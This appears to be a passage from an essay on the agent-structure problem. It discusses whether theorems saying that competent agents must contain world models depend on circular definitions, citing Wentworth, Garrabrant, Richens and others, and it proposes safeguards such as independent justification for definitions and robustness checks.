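Researchers risk adjusting the definitions until the theorem is true. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis argued that a system that controls distant outcomes must predict and counteract other influences, and that any internal process that lets it do this is a world model "by definition". That definition leaves nothing to prove about whether such a system has a world model. The same problem came up in 2019 with the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same trigger. If the definitions are loose enough, the wasp's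 evolutionary history supplies both a world model and a search, and we would learn very little about wasps from a theorem that covers them in this way.

In the longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture, the agent-like architecture may be in the program itself, in its causal history (including evolution), or in whatever process brought the program to the observer's attention. This keeps look-up tables from being counterexamples, but it makes the theorem less useful for safety. We can't predict what a table will do in an environment its rows don't cover just by knowing that its history included a planner.

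One safeguard is to have a reason for each definition that doesn't depend on the theorem. Richens and colleagues do fairly well here. They took their definition of a world model from reinforcement learning, where planning systems already use such models, and people can measure competence. But the term "world model" has no settled meaning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds people using it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models of how an environment changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes that a useful world model must predict what happens when an agent intervenes, and which hidden variables matter for control. The extracted probabilities meet the first requirement in a simple environment, but the 2025 theorem has no hidden variables.

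Their goals have less independent support than the goal in Harwood and colleagues' result. That goal is maximising a reward, which researchers already used for other reasons. It yields n log m bits, a weaker conclusion than extracting a whole world model, which has so far required goals that closely resemble questions about the model.

Another safeguard is to change the definitions and see whether the proof still works. The world model theorem still held when Cifuentes allowed random choices and far fewer goals, and Nayebi proved a version for average performance. It fails for goals that concern only the next step and for goals phrased in terms of observations. A single reward gives only part of the model. The theorem therefore depends more on the goals than on the kind of agent, so a sceptic should question the goals.

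Experiments can also be circular. To show that a network uses a world model, researchers sometimes alter the supposed model inside it and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that assuming an agent responds sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

Wentworth's rules for settling his problem create a related risk that its statement will be revised only to exclude a counterexample. A proof may use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to cover all of them, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem carries over from one system of arithmetic to any other that is expressive enough. When Flint asked whether one counterexample would be enough, Wentworth said it could be in principle, but that he might well decide the problem description had missed something. Revising a statement after a counterexample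 is often good mathematics, as Lakatos showed, but it is safest when the new condition has its own justification. Robustness has a justification beyond excluding Flint's program, because Wentworth had intended it from the start and left it out by accident.

Combining two theorems can also make a disputed definition matter less. Suppose researchers proved that policies which perform well in one set of environments have a high S, and separately that policies with a high S keep pursuing the same outcomes in a wider set. Together, these results would imply that policies of limited size which perform well in the first set keep pursuing the same outcomes in the wider one. Because S doesn't appear in that statement, someone who thinks S is a poor definition of agent structure could still understand the prediction and test it on real systems.
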